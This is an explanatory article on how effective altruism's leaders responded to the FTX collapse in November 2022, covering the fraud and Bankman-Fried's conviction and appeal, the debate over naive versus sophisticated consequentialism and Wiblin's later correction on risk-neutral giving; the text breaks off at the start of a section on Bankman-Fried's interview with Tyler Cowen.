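# How effective altruism's leaders answered the FTX collapse: the statements of November 2022 and the dispute over naive consequentialism

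## What happened at FTX, and what "naive consequentialism" means

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and to do it. It took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford, and its members donate money and devote their careers to causes such as preventing malaria, improving animal welfare and reducing risks to humanity's survival. By 2022 its best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who described himself as a utilitarian and planned to give away most of his fortune. That November his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt with billions of dollars in customer money missing.

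Effective altruism's leaders condemned Sam Bankman-Fried within days of FTX's collapse. Several also condemned "naive consequentialism", a way of reasoning that critics thought he had learned from the movement.

### The exchange and the trading firm

Bankman-Fried started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency hedge fund, in 2017 and opened FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, two years later. Customers of an exchange deposit dollars or coins, trade with one another, and pay the exchange a fee. The deposits still belong to the customers, and FTX's terms of service barred the company from using them for its own purposes.

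Although Alameda was a separate business on paper, Bankman-Fried had a great deal of control over both it and FTX, according to ABI's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), a bankruptcy institute's summary of the later appeal ruling. He was Alameda's chief executive until 2021. Alameda also became FTX's largest customer and its market maker, the firm that stands ready to buy or sell so that others can trade.

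Customers' money reached Alameda in two ways, the simpler of which was bank transfer. Some customers who wanted dollars in their FTX accounts sent them to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, according to the US securities regulator's complaint, as reported in Fox Business's *SEC charges Bankman-Fried for alleged 'massive, years-long fraud'*. Their FTX accounts then showed a balance while Alameda had the cash.

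Customer money also reached Alameda through credit. An exchange normally protects its customers from one another by limiting what each can borrow and selling a trader's positions when losses eat into the collateral. Bankman-Fried exempted Alameda from FTX's protections and gave it what the SEC called a "virtually unlimited" line of credit. Alameda could therefore take out far more than it had put in, and the difference came from other customers' deposits. Meanwhile, he told investors that Alameda was a customer like any other.

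All of this could stay hidden while prices rose. In 2022 the cryptocurrency market crashed, Alameda's net asset value fell from $40 billion to $10 billion, and its lenders wanted their money back. Bankman-Fried used FTX deposits to repay them. Deposits also went into venture investments, political donations and property in the Bahamas.

FTX collapsed in ten days. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported, from a leaked balance sheet, that a large part of Alameda's assets consisted of FTT, a token FTX had issued. On 6 November the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that Binance would sell its FTT, and FTX's customers began withdrawing their money. The next day Bankman-Fried assured them in a tweet, which he later deleted, that FTX did not invest client assets. FTX stopped paying withdrawals on 8 November. Binance provisionally agreed to buy the company the same day and backed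 out the next. On 11 November Bankman-Fried resigned and FTX filed for bankruptcy.

### The outcome in court

Police in the Bahamas arrested Sam Bankman-Fried in December 2022. A New York jury convicted him in November 2023 on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, after three of his former executives testified for the prosecution under plea deals, as Courthouse News reported in *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried’s bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction*. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, figures that Neumeister (2026) repeated for the Associated Press in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*.

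Judge Lewis Kaplan refused Sam Bankman-Fried a new trial in April 2026. On 12 June the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in Manhattan, upheld the conviction, the sentence and the forfeiture, and gave no weight to Bankman-Fried's belief that the customers would get their money back.

Bankman-Fried has applied to President Trump for a pardon and asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, and both requests are outstanding. White, who writes a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry, pointed out in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* that he had asked for a "pardon after completion of sentence", which would restore rights such as voting but would not let him out early. EconoTimes reported in *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) that he filed the Supreme Court petition on 10 September, that the government's answer was due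 on 16 November, and that the docket listed no date for a decision. He still maintains that he is innocent and that FTX suffered a bank run.

Measured in dollars, FTX's customers have roughly got their money back. By the summer of 2026 the bankruptcy estate had paid customers 105% of their approved claims, helped a good deal by the rise in value of a stake in the AI company Anthropic that Bankman-Fried had bought. But the bankruptcy court valued those claims at prices from 11 November 2022, near the bottom of the market, so customers who had held bitcoin missed its whole recovery. Some claims remain in dispute.

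### Bankman-Fried and the movement

Sam Bankman-Fried's ties to effective altruism began before he was rich. In 2012, as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he had lunch with William MacAskill, a young Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders. MacAskill was then promoting earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. The argument was that a charity that hires a capable graduate gets one worker, who may be only slightly better than the next applicant. If the graduate instead becomes a trader and gives away half of a large salary, the donations may pay for several workers whom the charity could not otherwise have hired.

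Adam Fisher told the story of that lunch in a profile for Sequoia Capital, an investor in FTX, a few weeks before the collapse. Fisher wrote that Bankman-Fried heard the pitch as "applied utilitarianism" and agreed on the spot. The profile was close to advertising, and Fisher had every reason to make the story neat, but its outline is not in dispute. Bankman-Fried went to the trading firm Jane Street and donated a large share of his pay. In 2017 he left for a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the organisation that runs much of the movement's shared work, and soon afterwards founded Alameda with Tara Mac Aulay, the Centre's former head. Mac Aulay and several colleagues broke with him early in 2018, partly over his business ethics.

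That break did little harm to his standing. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, which MacAskill had co-founded, presented Bankman-Fried on its website as a success of earning to give. Rob Wiblin, who hosts its podcast, interviewed him at length in the spring of 2022. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body financed by FTX's principals, had opened that February to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects, and by September it had committed about $160 million. MacAskill advised it without pay. When FTX failed, people across the movement lost a funder they had publicly held up as an example.

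### A standard for acts and a method for choosing them

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, judges consequences only by their effect on well-being. Stated this way, the view seems to permit any lie or theft that pays for enough bed nets. The usual reply is that this objection conflates two separate things.

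A theory of right action can be a standard, which says what makes an act right whether or not anyone had it in mind, or a method that a person follows when deciding what to do. The philosopher R. Eugene Bales drew this distinction for utilitarianism in 1971, and John Stuart Mill made essentially the same point a century earlier, when he remarked that sailors go to sea with the astronomical calculations already done. The positions of the stars determine whether a navigator's course is correct, but it doesn't follow that the navigator should calculate those positions during a storm.

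*Naive consequentialism* uses consequences as both the standard for judging acts and the method for choosing them. A person following it decides each act by directly estimating its consequences, and breaks ordinary moral rules whenever the estimate favours doing so. *Sophisticated consequentialism* keeps the same standard, but the person follows rules, habits and promises in practice because doing so is expected to turn out better. Peter Railton named the sophisticated version in a 1984 paper concerned more with friendship and marriage than with fraud. His worry was that a husband who calculates whether to be kind to his wife is missing something, even by consequentialist standards.

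For example, Maria has promised to spend Saturday helping a friend move. On Friday a client offers her $600 for the same day's work, and she would donate all of it to a charity that hands out malaria nets. She estimates the friend's lost help and annoyance as equivalent to a $100 loss. By that count, breaking the promise does $500 more good than keeping it, so a naive consequentialist would break it, and would do the same next month if a similar offer came.

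A sophisticated consequentialist in Maria's place would want to know how far to trust Friday's estimate. Say that nine such breaches in ten go as she expects, and the tenth goes badly: the friend misses the deadline for handing back the keys, loses the deposit and the new flat, and tells everyone why. Put that at $10,000. The expected value of a breach, meaning the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up, is then

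0.9 × $500 − 0.1 × $10,000 = −$550.

Maria loses an average of $550 each time she breaks a promise, although on the Friday she expects to gain $500. That average doesn't include the loss of trust, which can't be assigned to any one Saturday. Once her friends learn that she keeps promises only when her calculations favor it, her promises are of little use to them or to her.

She should include the bad tenth case in the Friday sum if she can. Someone who foresaw every cost and weighed it fairly would not need rules, since the two methods would always recommend the same act. The argument for rules is that people who already want the $600 tend to leave out costs that are slow, spread out or embarrassing, and they err in the same direction every time. This empirical claim is plausible, and it becomes more so as the sums get bigger and fewer people can check them.

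Someone who accepts common-sense moral constraints, such as prohibitions on lying and stealing that hold even when breaking them seems useful, would also help her friend move, but simply because she promised to. She and the sophisticated consequentialist would almost always act the same way. They differ only when breaking the promise really would be best, even after counting all the hidden costs. The sophisticated consequentialist has to grant that breaking it would then be right, even while refusing on policy to look for such cases, and the believer in constraints does not. Either of them can sincerely say "we reject naive consequentialism", so a reader can't tell from that statement which view the speaker holds.

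### Warnings before November 2022

People in the movement had been writing against rule-breaking for years before FTX failed, and had given several different reasons.

The Centre for Effective Altruism included integrity in the Guiding Principles it published in 2017. "We strive to be honest and trustworthy", the Centre wrote, because trust, cooperation and accurate information are essential to doing good. It also committed to the "rules of good conduct" that let communities thrive. A sophisticated consequentialist would justify honesty in the same way, by the good it makes possible.

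In 2018 Wiblin interviewed Stefan Schubert, a researcher at Oxford, for the 80,000 Hours podcast, and the organisation put the conclusion in the episode's title, that it is "a bad idea to break the rules", even for a good cause. Schubert's reasoning starts from the reputation that members of a movement share. Someone who breaks a rule gets the benefit alone, while thousands of others with the same goals suffer part of the harm. A person who counts only the immediate effects will miss most of that harm.

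Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher among the movement's founders, made a similar point in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on the risks to humanity's survival. In a passage advising readers on integrity, he wrote that when the stakes are immense and others are slow to act, people feel licensed to do "whatever it takes to succeed", and that one person who gives in to that could "stain the whole cause". The passage describes the temptation uncomfortably well, but it is only a few sentences long, in a book that mainly makes readers feel that the stakes are immense.

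Two more warnings came in the last months before the collapse. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published an essay in September 2022 on the dangers of maximising. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* had appeared in August, and passages from it were among the first things he pointed to when FTX failed. One passage gives two reasons against doing harm for the sake of the long-term future. The first is the familiar practical one, that naive calculations in favour of a harmful act are "almost never correct". The second is that it is plausibly wrong to do harm "even when doing so will bring about the best outcome". A consequentialist of either kind has to reject the second reason, because it is a constraint that would forbid the fraud even if all of Bankman-Fried's bets had paid off.

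## What MacAskill, Karnofsky, Wiblin and others said in the week of the collapse

Leading effective altruists began responding to the collapse on 10 November 2022, two days after FTX stopped paying withdrawals and a day before it filed for bankruptcy. Most wrote on Twitter or on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site. They all condemned fraud, but for different reasons. Over the next few weeks, other members of the movement argued about whether those reasons were sound and sincerely held.

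### Karnofsky and the Future Fund team

Karnofsky (2022) wrote *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* mainly for people worried about grants. He said that Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX but would pause most new funding for long-term causes for a month or so. On whether FTX had committed fraud, he said he didn't understand the situation very well and had read the same news stories as everyone else. He answered "No" to the separate question of whether fraud could be justified if it raised huge amounts for good causes.

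Karnofsky gave his reasons briefly. He disliked "end justify the means"-type reasoning, and his version of effective altruism was about "being a good citizen, while ambitiously working toward a better world". He also repeated a point from his September essay on maximising, that the movement works best with "a strong dose of pluralism and moderation". Someone who gives weight to several moral views will rarely commit fraud because one of them justifies it. Karnofsky didn't say which of those views forbids fraud, or whether the others could ever outweigh it.

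On 13 November he added a note at the top saying that he now thought it "very likely that FTX engaged in outrageous, unacceptable fraud" and that he was furious. He pointed readers to other people's statements, including Wiblin's and MacAskill's.

A commenter called ofer brought up how Karnofsky had promoted GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, in 2007 by asking for charity recommendations on a web forum under one name and recommending GiveWell under another. Another commenter replied that Karnofsky had told this story to a meeting of the movement's leaders around 2017, as an example of ends-justify-the-means reasoning. So he had disowned that reasoning well before FTX failed.

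The people who ran the FTX Future Fund announced their resignation early on 11 November in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), which MacAskill also signed. They condemned deception "in the strongest possible terms", but only "to the extent that" FTX's leaders may have engaged in it. They apologised to the many grantees who would probably never get their money. They gave their moral grounds in one sentence, writing that being a good actor means trying to act with honesty and integrity.

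### Wiblin and MacAskill

Wiblin had waited for the Future Fund team to speak first. In *My reaction to FTX* (2022), a Twitter thread he copied to the Forum on 11 November, he said he was appalled. He hedged once, near the start, writing that if media reports were "at all accurate", at least two people high up at FTX and Alameda had done something inexcusable. After that he wrote as though the reports were true, saying that the depositors "didn't stand to gain on the upside" and had unknowingly taken on an enormous risk of loss.

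Wiblin wrote that "no plausible ethics" permits someone to lose money trading and then bet other people's money in the hope of winning it back. This is very nearly right. A believer in moral constraints objects to taking the money, and a sophisticated consequentialist objects to a policy that, as Wiblin pointed out, has ruined banks throughout history. But a naive consequentialist who liked the odds would place the bet, so Wiblin's claim is true only if naive consequentialism isn't a plausible ethics, and he didn't argue for that.

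Wiblin admitted that he and others had made a mistake of judgement by trusting people who had not yet earned it. He didn't mention utilitarianism or ask whether the movement's ideas had played any part in the collapse.

MacAskill posted a thread later the same day and reposted it on the Forum on 12 November as *A personal statement on FTX* (2022). He thought it "more likely than not" that FTX's leaders had used customer deposits to bail out Alameda, and he promised to apologise if new information cleared them. If they had deceived people, he wrote, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community", and Bankman-Fried must have thought himself above the "integrity, honesty, and the respect of common-sense moral constraints" that the community had emphasised for years. As evidence of that emphasis, MacAskill attached passages from his own book and Ord's, and linked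 to Karnofsky's essay and the Centre for Effective Altruism's Guiding Principles.

MacAskill admitted more than anyone else that day. FTX had enjoyed goodwill that came partly from ideas he had spent his career promoting, and he wrote, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." He recalled that people inside and outside the movement had worried that someone would misuse its ideas and cause harm. He had thought this "speculative and unlikely", but now wrote that he "was probably wrong".

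### The organisations and a donor

The Centre for Effective Altruism took the same position as MacAskill, more briefly, in its *Statement on recent events* (2022), posted on 12 November. It said that if Bankman-Fried and other executives had lied to customers or defrauded them, they had not followed the movement's principles. The statement did not mention that the Centre had employed Bankman-Fried in 2017.

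80,000 Hours had more to admit. Its page, *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022), which gives no day in November, acknowledged that the organisation had celebrated Bankman-Fried, held him up as a positive example and encouraged him to earn to give. The organisation did not know whether anything illegal had happened, but it "unequivocally" condemned any immoral or illegal actions that "may have taken place", without giving an argument for doing so. It began removing the passages that praised Bankman-Fried, but kept some for transparency. Later updates added a link to further comments by Wiblin (24 November), recorded the removal of links recommending the Future Fund (30 November) and noted the criminal charges (16 December).

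Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune Open Philanthropy gives away, tweeted that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or "provided a convenient rationalization" for it. "Either is bad," he added. Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) quoted him on 14 November. MacAskill and the Centre had said that Bankman-Fried abandoned the movement's principles, while Moskovitz allowed that he might have been using them.

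None of these people used the phrase "naive consequentialism" in their statements. Karnofsky and MacAskill attacked the reasoning that the ends justify the means. MacAskill came closest to the phrase when he attached a passage from his book about naive calculations, and a commenter on the Forum, Lukio, wrote on 11 November of what might look good "on paper for a naive utilitarian". The wording matters a little, because "the ends don't justify the means" can express either of the two objections in MacAskill's book, and he made both in his thread. He appealed to constraints, which rule out some means whatever they achieve, and he warned anyone who thought they were an exception that "you're duping yourself", meaning that they had miscalculated.

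### Hubinger's argument from inside utilitarianism

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who posts as evhub, published *We must be very clear* (2022) about an hour after Karnofsky's post. He urged everyone in the movement with a public platform to condemn fraud committed for its sake, whatever FTX turned out to have done. He described himself as "about as hardcore of a total utilitarian as it is possible to be", so he tried to give reasons that a utilitarian could accept, without appealing to any moral constraints.

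He began by arguing that people run on "corrupted hardware", in a phrase familiar on the Forum, meaning that they are very good at persuading themselves that taking money and power for themselves benefits everyone. Someone who finds a convincing case for stealing should therefore suspect that they are deceiving themselves.

Hubinger also mentioned the unilateralist's curse, without explaining it. The curse arises when several people could each take some step alone, and each judges its merits with some error. The step then happens if even one of them errs far enough in its favour. Suppose ten people could each do something harmful, and each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. People can reduce this risk by giving weight to the others' judgement and holding back when the others would. This is hard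 to do with fraud, because asking honest colleagues whether to take customers' money would probably end the scheme.

Hubinger's last general reason was that a binding commitment is valuable, because someone who can credibly promise never to commit fraud is a safer partner and gets cooperation that others don't. Two readers objected that making the promise isn't enough to make it credible. When a company founder promised in the comments never to commit fraud, Lukas Gloor answered that anyone planning a fraud would say the same.

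Hubinger added that in this case the damage would probably outweigh everything FTX had given away. David Mears, another commenter, thought this undermined the condemnation. If fraud is wrong because of what follows when it is discovered, the same argument would defend a fraud that did more good than harm. Hubinger replied that this was an extra point for people his main reasons had not convinced. But Mears's objection also applies to the main reasons, because they are all about what tends to happen.

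### "A few billion is quite a lot"

A commenter called Yellow wrote that committing to principles has strong advantages, but "surely they're not infinitely advantageous right? A few billion is quite a lot." Many readers voted to disagree, which is odd because the remark is plainly true.

An illustration with invented figures makes the point exact. Let a fraud do an amount of good G if it stays hidden and an amount of harm L if it comes out, and let p be the chance that it comes out. Its expected value is

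(1 − p) × G − p × L,

which is above zero whenever p is less than G/(G + L). For G = $5 billion and L = $50 billion, the break-even point is 5/55, or about 9%. A utilitarian who puts the chance of exposure at 5% expects to do $2.25 billion of good.

Hubinger's reasons all change the numbers in this calculation. Self-deception means the 5% is probably too low, and if the true chance is 20%, the fraud has an expected loss of $6 billion. The harm to the movement's reputation raises L. Michael St. Jules, also in the comments, argued that G was smaller than it looked, because the movement was already struggling to spend its money well and extra donations would do less good than earlier ones. But no finite L brings the break-even point to zero. Even if L were $500 billion, fraud would still pay when the chance of exposure was below about 1%. This kind of argument can make fraud a terrible bet in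 almost every real case, but it can't produce an absolute ban.

Gloor's reply to Yellow was the best in the thread. He first argued, on practical grounds, that nobody can be sure enough of getting away with it, and that a businessman who has lost half a billion out of thirty billion would do better to confess and ask for a bailout. He then turned from that single decision to how a person should decide in advance to live, and argued that the case for integrity doesn't need to be infinitely strong. It only has to beat the alternatives on average across the situations that person can expect to meet.

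The obvious alternative is to act with integrity unless $100 billion is at stake and discovery is almost impossible. Gloor answered that keeping this option open "changes you" and has a downside every day, even when it isn't used. A person has to think about deceit long beforehand to notice the right moment, and has to stay guarded about his motives to be able to deceive when it comes, whereas people of high integrity tend to volunteer theirs.

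Gloor gave no figures, but extending the calculation above shows how much changing the question changes the result. Suppose a founder has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever having the opportunity to commit the fraud worth $2.25 billion, so the option to commit it is worth $2.25 million to him today. If he hopes to raise $1 billion over his career from people who trust him, and his guardedness loses him just 1% of that money, the option has cost him $10 million.

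This is still an argument from consequences, and it depends on a psychological claim, that people can't stay prepared to commit fraud without it affecting the rest of their conduct. That seems true of most people but less clearly true of someone who already lies easily, who is the person it is most important for the policy to influence. David Mathers made the related point under Wiblin's post that most members take the standard warnings to heart, but those who make the most money tend to be the least averse to risk and so are probably the most likely to ignore them. He added that this might not be what happened at FTX.

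### Could people who accept exceptions condemn all fraud?

Hubinger wanted a clear public line, but Oliver Habryka, who runs the neighbouring forum LessWrong, thought that line was dishonest. On 23 November, Rowe, Wildeford and Davis (2022) condemned any potential fraud at FTX "unequivocally and in the strongest possible terms" in *Rethink Priorities’ Leadership Statement on the FTX situation*, posted on behalf of the research organisation. Habryka made his case in a comment under the statement the next day.

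Habryka wrote that these were "not sentences that anyone I worked with in EA believed a month ago". He had discussed with prominent members whether to lie to Nazi officials about Jews hidden in one's closet, and they had not been absolutists then. He imagined an exchange that regulations left with no lawful course, so that a small fraud was the least bad option, or an employee acting under a threat to his family. He agreed that the fraud people knew about was very bad and worth condemning, but he objected to condemning a whole category before anyone knew what it included.

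In the replies, Linch pointed out that the statement covered only events at FTX. Jason, another regular commenter, pointed out that a journalist will quote one sentence, which has to make sense by itself.

Hubinger joined the discussion on 28 November because Habryka had also criticised his post. He said his reasons against fraud don't apply to lying to Nazis, since the liar isn't seizing money or power, and someone willing to tell that lie is a more trustworthy ally. He added that people say murder is wrong without making an exception for Hitler. Habryka answered that Hubinger couldn't condemn a category and then exclude the cases his reasons didn't cover. He offered a harder case, in which a Jewish student hides his religion to escape discrimination over a scholarship and gives away part of the money.

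The two also disagreed about how to draw moral lines. Hubinger thought people should draw them before learning the facts of a particular scandal, since otherwise nobody can rely on them. Habryka thought the lines should change with the facts about how much harm fraud does and how coercive the surroundings are.

On 29 November Hubinger edited his post. He now calls the matter "a thorny moral question", says he doesn't have all the answers, and describes fraud for the cause as "basically unacceptable". By writing "basically", he grants most of what Habryka was asking for. As Jack Malde had argued early on, a utilitarian can sincerely hold a firm rule against fraud, because a rule without exceptions has better results than a rule with them. But a utilitarian who holds the rule for that reason still can't sincerely say that no exception could ever be right.

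### Appearances and hedging

Other members disliked the timing of this sudden enthusiasm for rules. They argued that nobody had learned anything new from one man's crime about whether utilitarianism is true, so the enthusiasm looked like self-protection. The complaint is fair where the theory's truth is concerned, but FTX was some evidence about how people behave when they use the theory as a method, and that is a respectable reason to praise rules more loudly.

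Chase Carter, a newcomer to effective altruism, had assumed that most members knew FTX was selling tokens that amounted to Ponzi schemes and were fine with it "because consequentialism". Carter asked why they were outraged by FTX's use of deposits when they had not been outraged by the tokens. Zach Furman replied that FTX's traders had chosen a risk, whereas its depositors had been told there wasn't one. Wiblin had drawn much the same distinction in his thread. The distinction holds for buyers who understood the tokens, but Carter's point was that many didn't.

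There is better evidence that appearances mattered before the collapse. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing* (2022), Habryka disclosed that he had once sworn his staff to secrecy and told them of apparently illegal things he had heard about Bankman-Fried. The rumours were unconfirmed, but they led him to avoid doing business with Bankman-Fried. He had also written warnings that he never sent. Rob Bensinger suspected that people with doubts kept quiet partly because the movement had been working too hard to keep its brand immaculate.

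An anonymous user also accused Karnofsky and MacAskill of equivocating, in the December 2022 post *I'm less approving of the EA community now*. The user praised Wiblin by contrast, and read MacAskill's thread as an attempt to minimise the event and distance himself from Bankman-Fried. Wiblin's and MacAskill's statements do differ in tone, since Wiblin used "if" once and MacAskill made every sentence condemning Bankman-Fried conditional. A commenter on the post defended MacAskill, arguing that admitting uncertainty during a witch hunt is a virtue even when there is a witch.

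Both men were unsure what had happened, but neither doubted that fraud was wrong. Their uncertainty was defensible for a day or so. On the evening of 11 November, Alex Flint was still asking on the Forum whether anyone had enough information to allege fraud, given that banks routinely lend out deposits. Others answered that FTX was an exchange whose terms forbade such lending, and by the next day the bankruptcy filings had made his question hard to sustain.

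The leaders' omissions about their own roles were more serious. Milan Griffes asked MacAskill whether he had mentored Bankman-Fried, what checks he had made before advising the Future Fund, and whether he had known of the 2018 dispute at Alameda. MacAskill covered none of this in his thread, and he returned to the subject in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024). Ozzie Gooen was disturbed that Karnofsky's post contained no apology. In March 2023 Karnofsky replied that no one had held official responsibility for the movement's relationship with FTX. He also disclosed that in 2018 he had heard accusations that Bankman-Fried misled people, which had made him "vaguely nervous". He wished he had asked whether the movement needed to keep its distance.

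### Giving the money back

Some members thought these statements counted for little. "Verbally condemning fraud is a rather low bar," Jason wrote within hours of Hubinger's post. He thought the harder question was whether people holding FTX grants should return them. Devin Kalish agreed that condemnation was easy now that FTX had no more to give. His test was whether the movement would refuse the money if Bankman-Fried made a few billion some other way. Nathan Young wrote in December that the movement would have taken Bankman-Fried's money if he had "gotten away with it", which made Young doubt the movement's sincerity. But taking the money would show that the condemnation was insincere only if people knew about the fraud, not if they had been deceived.

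The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, quickly met Jason's test. It had received $1.25 million from FTX's foundation earlier that year. On 15 November its head, Paul Christiano, announced that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that the Center would set it aside and return it. The Center paid it to the bankruptcy estate in November 2023.

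Christiano called this an easy decision because the Center had spent little of the grant and had other donors ready to replace it. He thought the decision was much harder for groups that had already spent their grants. Some grantees might also have no choice. Rethink Priorities was already taking legal advice on clawbacks, which are a bankruptcy estate's claims to recover money paid out before the failure, and a grantee who pays under legal pressure doesn't show much about their principles. Christiano made his promise four days after the bankruptcy filing, when it was still unclear what the estate would demand from anyone.

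## What Wiblin and Karnofsky corrected in their movement's ideas

In the week of the collapse, leading effective altruists mostly talked about conduct. Two of them later revised ideas they had published before it. Wiblin corrected what he had said about how much risk a donor should take, and Karnofsky withdrew some of his reassurance about a movement built on maximising.

### A 10% chance of $15 billion

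Wiblin recorded his interview with Bankman-Fried in February 2022, and 80,000 Hours released it as *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (2022) on 14 April. Wiblin wrote in the description that someone choosing between a certain $1 million and a 10% chance of $15 million to spend on themselves should play it safe. But he thought someone choosing between donating a certain $1 billion and a 10% chance of donating $15 billion should take the gamble and "swing for the fences". He called this Bankman-Fried's "totally rational but rarely seen high-risk approach to philanthropy".

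Risk neutrality means choosing the option with the highest expected value, however widely its outcomes vary. A 10% chance of $15 billion has an expected payout of $1.5 billion, more than a guaranteed $1 billion.

For most donors this is good advice. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, who attacked the passage after the collapse in Slow Boring's *Some thoughts on the FTX collapse*, granted that if a hundred effective altruists each faced the choice at the scale of $1 million, all of them should gamble. Together they would raise $150 million on average instead of $100 million. Seven wins would be enough to beat the safe total, and if the bets are independent, the chance of at least seven is about 88%. A donor with a single bet worth billions has no other bets to offset a loss, and a 90% chance of losing the money.

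Yglesias also argued that the fifteenth billion does less good than the first, because grant-making and political advocacy have diminishing returns. Instability does harm too, since people don't want to join projects that may vanish without warning. Over mocktails, he had heard Bankman-Fried defend double-or-nothing bets and had taken it for bluster. The 80,000 Hours description convinced him that it was "the actual official doctrine". That endorsement made him doubt the judgement of the movement's leaders more than anything they had or hadn't known about FTX did.

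A reader of Slow Boring thought this unfair, because Wiblin had defined expected value as probability multiplied by the "goodness of the outcome", and each extra dollar can add less goodness than the last. The objection holds for Wiblin's definition but not for his example, because he went straight from the definition to taking the gamble, as though goodness rose in proportion to dollars.

### Wiblin's correction

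On 25 November, Wiblin (2022) said in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* that he entirely agreed with Yglesias and that calling the approach totally rational had been "somewhere between an oversimplification and an error".

One of Wiblin's reasons was diminishing returns. He estimated that a $15 billion foundation would more than double the money in the small, neglected fields Bankman-Fried cared most about, and perhaps multiply it by as much as five. A donor who funds the best projects first would end up paying for mediocre ones, and the last grant would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first.

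He thought it was equally important, perhaps more so, that a lost bet can leave the world worse off than if the donor had never given. People build organisations and careers around the money they expect from a foundation, and if it loses its endowment, they are left with half-finished work. Donors also tend to lose money at the same time, because most philanthropic risk-taking means investing in businesses, and a recession that ruins one donor's investments will shrink what the others can give. Even small donors therefore have a reason to be cautious, although each has little effect alone.

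Wiblin concluded that "one could make a theoretical case for either option", and that he leaned towards the certain billion. A simple model, not his own, shows how close the choice is. Let the value of a field's funding be the logarithm of the total, so that doubling the money does the same amount of good wherever it starts. If other donors supply W billion dollars, the two options add

certain $1 billion: ln((W + 1)/W)

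10% chance of $15 billion: 0.1 × ln((W + 15)/W).

At W = 3.75, where $15 billion would multiply the field's funding by five, the certain billion has the higher value, 0.236 against 0.161 for the gamble. At W = 15, where $15 billion would double the funding, the gamble's value is slightly higher, 0.069 against 0.065. The two options are equal at about W = 11.5.

The model makes the gamble look better than it is, because it assumes that a loss does no further damage and that other donors' funding doesn't change. At W = 15, the advantage disappears if a lost bet also does damage equivalent to removing about $80 million from the field, roughly 0.5% of its funding. Leaving organisations stranded could easily do that much damage.

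Returns hardly diminish at ordinary scales. Wiblin said that $15 million would add less than 1% to the fields he would want to fund, so in that case he would still take the 10% chance. He withdrew this advice only for sums in the billions.

Misha Yagudin replied on the Forum that even that concession was probably wrong. Preferring the certain billion implies that adding $15 billion cuts the value of a further dollar roughly threefold or more. Yagudin doubted that the drop was so steep, because Open Philanthropy had not raised its standards for global health grants very much when its funds changed substantially. He also complained that Wiblin had written about diminishing returns without looking at actual returns. Wiblin agreed that the matter wasn't settled.

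A later estimate by Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, gives Yagudin some support. In early 2023, Todd estimated that the movement's capital had fallen to about a third of its level the previous summer and that the value of an extra dollar had roughly doubled. Under logarithmic returns, that value would have tripled. Todd's figure was smaller because he allowed for future donations, so returns may diminish a little more slowly than in the model above.

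### Why had he published it?

Wiblin now said that risk neutrality about dollars would be "severely misguided", and that he had left out the complications "for the sake of simplicity". The same day, a Forum user called pseudonym asked him, if he had always thought so, what else 80,000 Hours had published that its staff didn't believe.

Wiblin replied on 29 November that he had held the cautious view for as long as he could recall. He said that by "totally rational" he had meant thinking in terms of expected value at all, rather than maximising expected dollars. He added that colleagues reviewed articles at length but rarely checked podcast episode descriptions. He wrote that more than 99.9% of listeners would never handle billions, so he had wanted to persuade them not to be too timid, and had assumed that the few very rich ones would have advisers. He acknowledged that he had "screwed up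 a bunch about this episode".

This is a believable account of what Wiblin thought, but a less convincing excuse. He had said that the April text was a clumsy summary of Bankman-Fried's views, yet in the transcript 80,000 Hours published, Wiblin himself says that in doing good "you kind of want to just be risk neutral". He also says that gambling $10 billion for an even chance of $20 billion or nothing is "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried, who had just guessed that donors could spend at least $100 billion before running short of good uses, replied, "Completely agree." When another user, davidc, posted this exchange, Wiblin called it "pretty cringe" and said he had noticed as he spoke that the bet had no expected gain but couldn't think of a better figure in time.

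The simplification also appeared outside podcasts. Freethought Blogs' *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022) quoted an article in which 80,000 Hours told readers that helping ten people is roughly ten times as good as helping one, so high-risk, high-reward options "can make more sense". The article is more guarded than the April text, but it starts from the same contrast between spending on oneself and giving.

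Bankman-Fried, whom Wiblin was interviewing, was one of the rare people the simplification could mislead. Later in the interview Wiblin asked him for the odds that he would end up giving away less than $1 billion. Bankman-Fried put them below 10% and said that "something real bad would have to happen". But someone who actually bet his whole fortune at even odds would have a 50% chance of losing it on the first bet. Wiblin didn't challenge the answer, and davidc wondered afterwards whether listeners should have treated the talk of radical gambles as a red flag.

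### Double or nothing with the Earth

Wiblin's correction was about money, but he still thought donors should maximise expected value, provided they measured the good properly. Bankman-Fried had already taken that idea to an extreme in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen released by Conversations with Tyler in March 2022.

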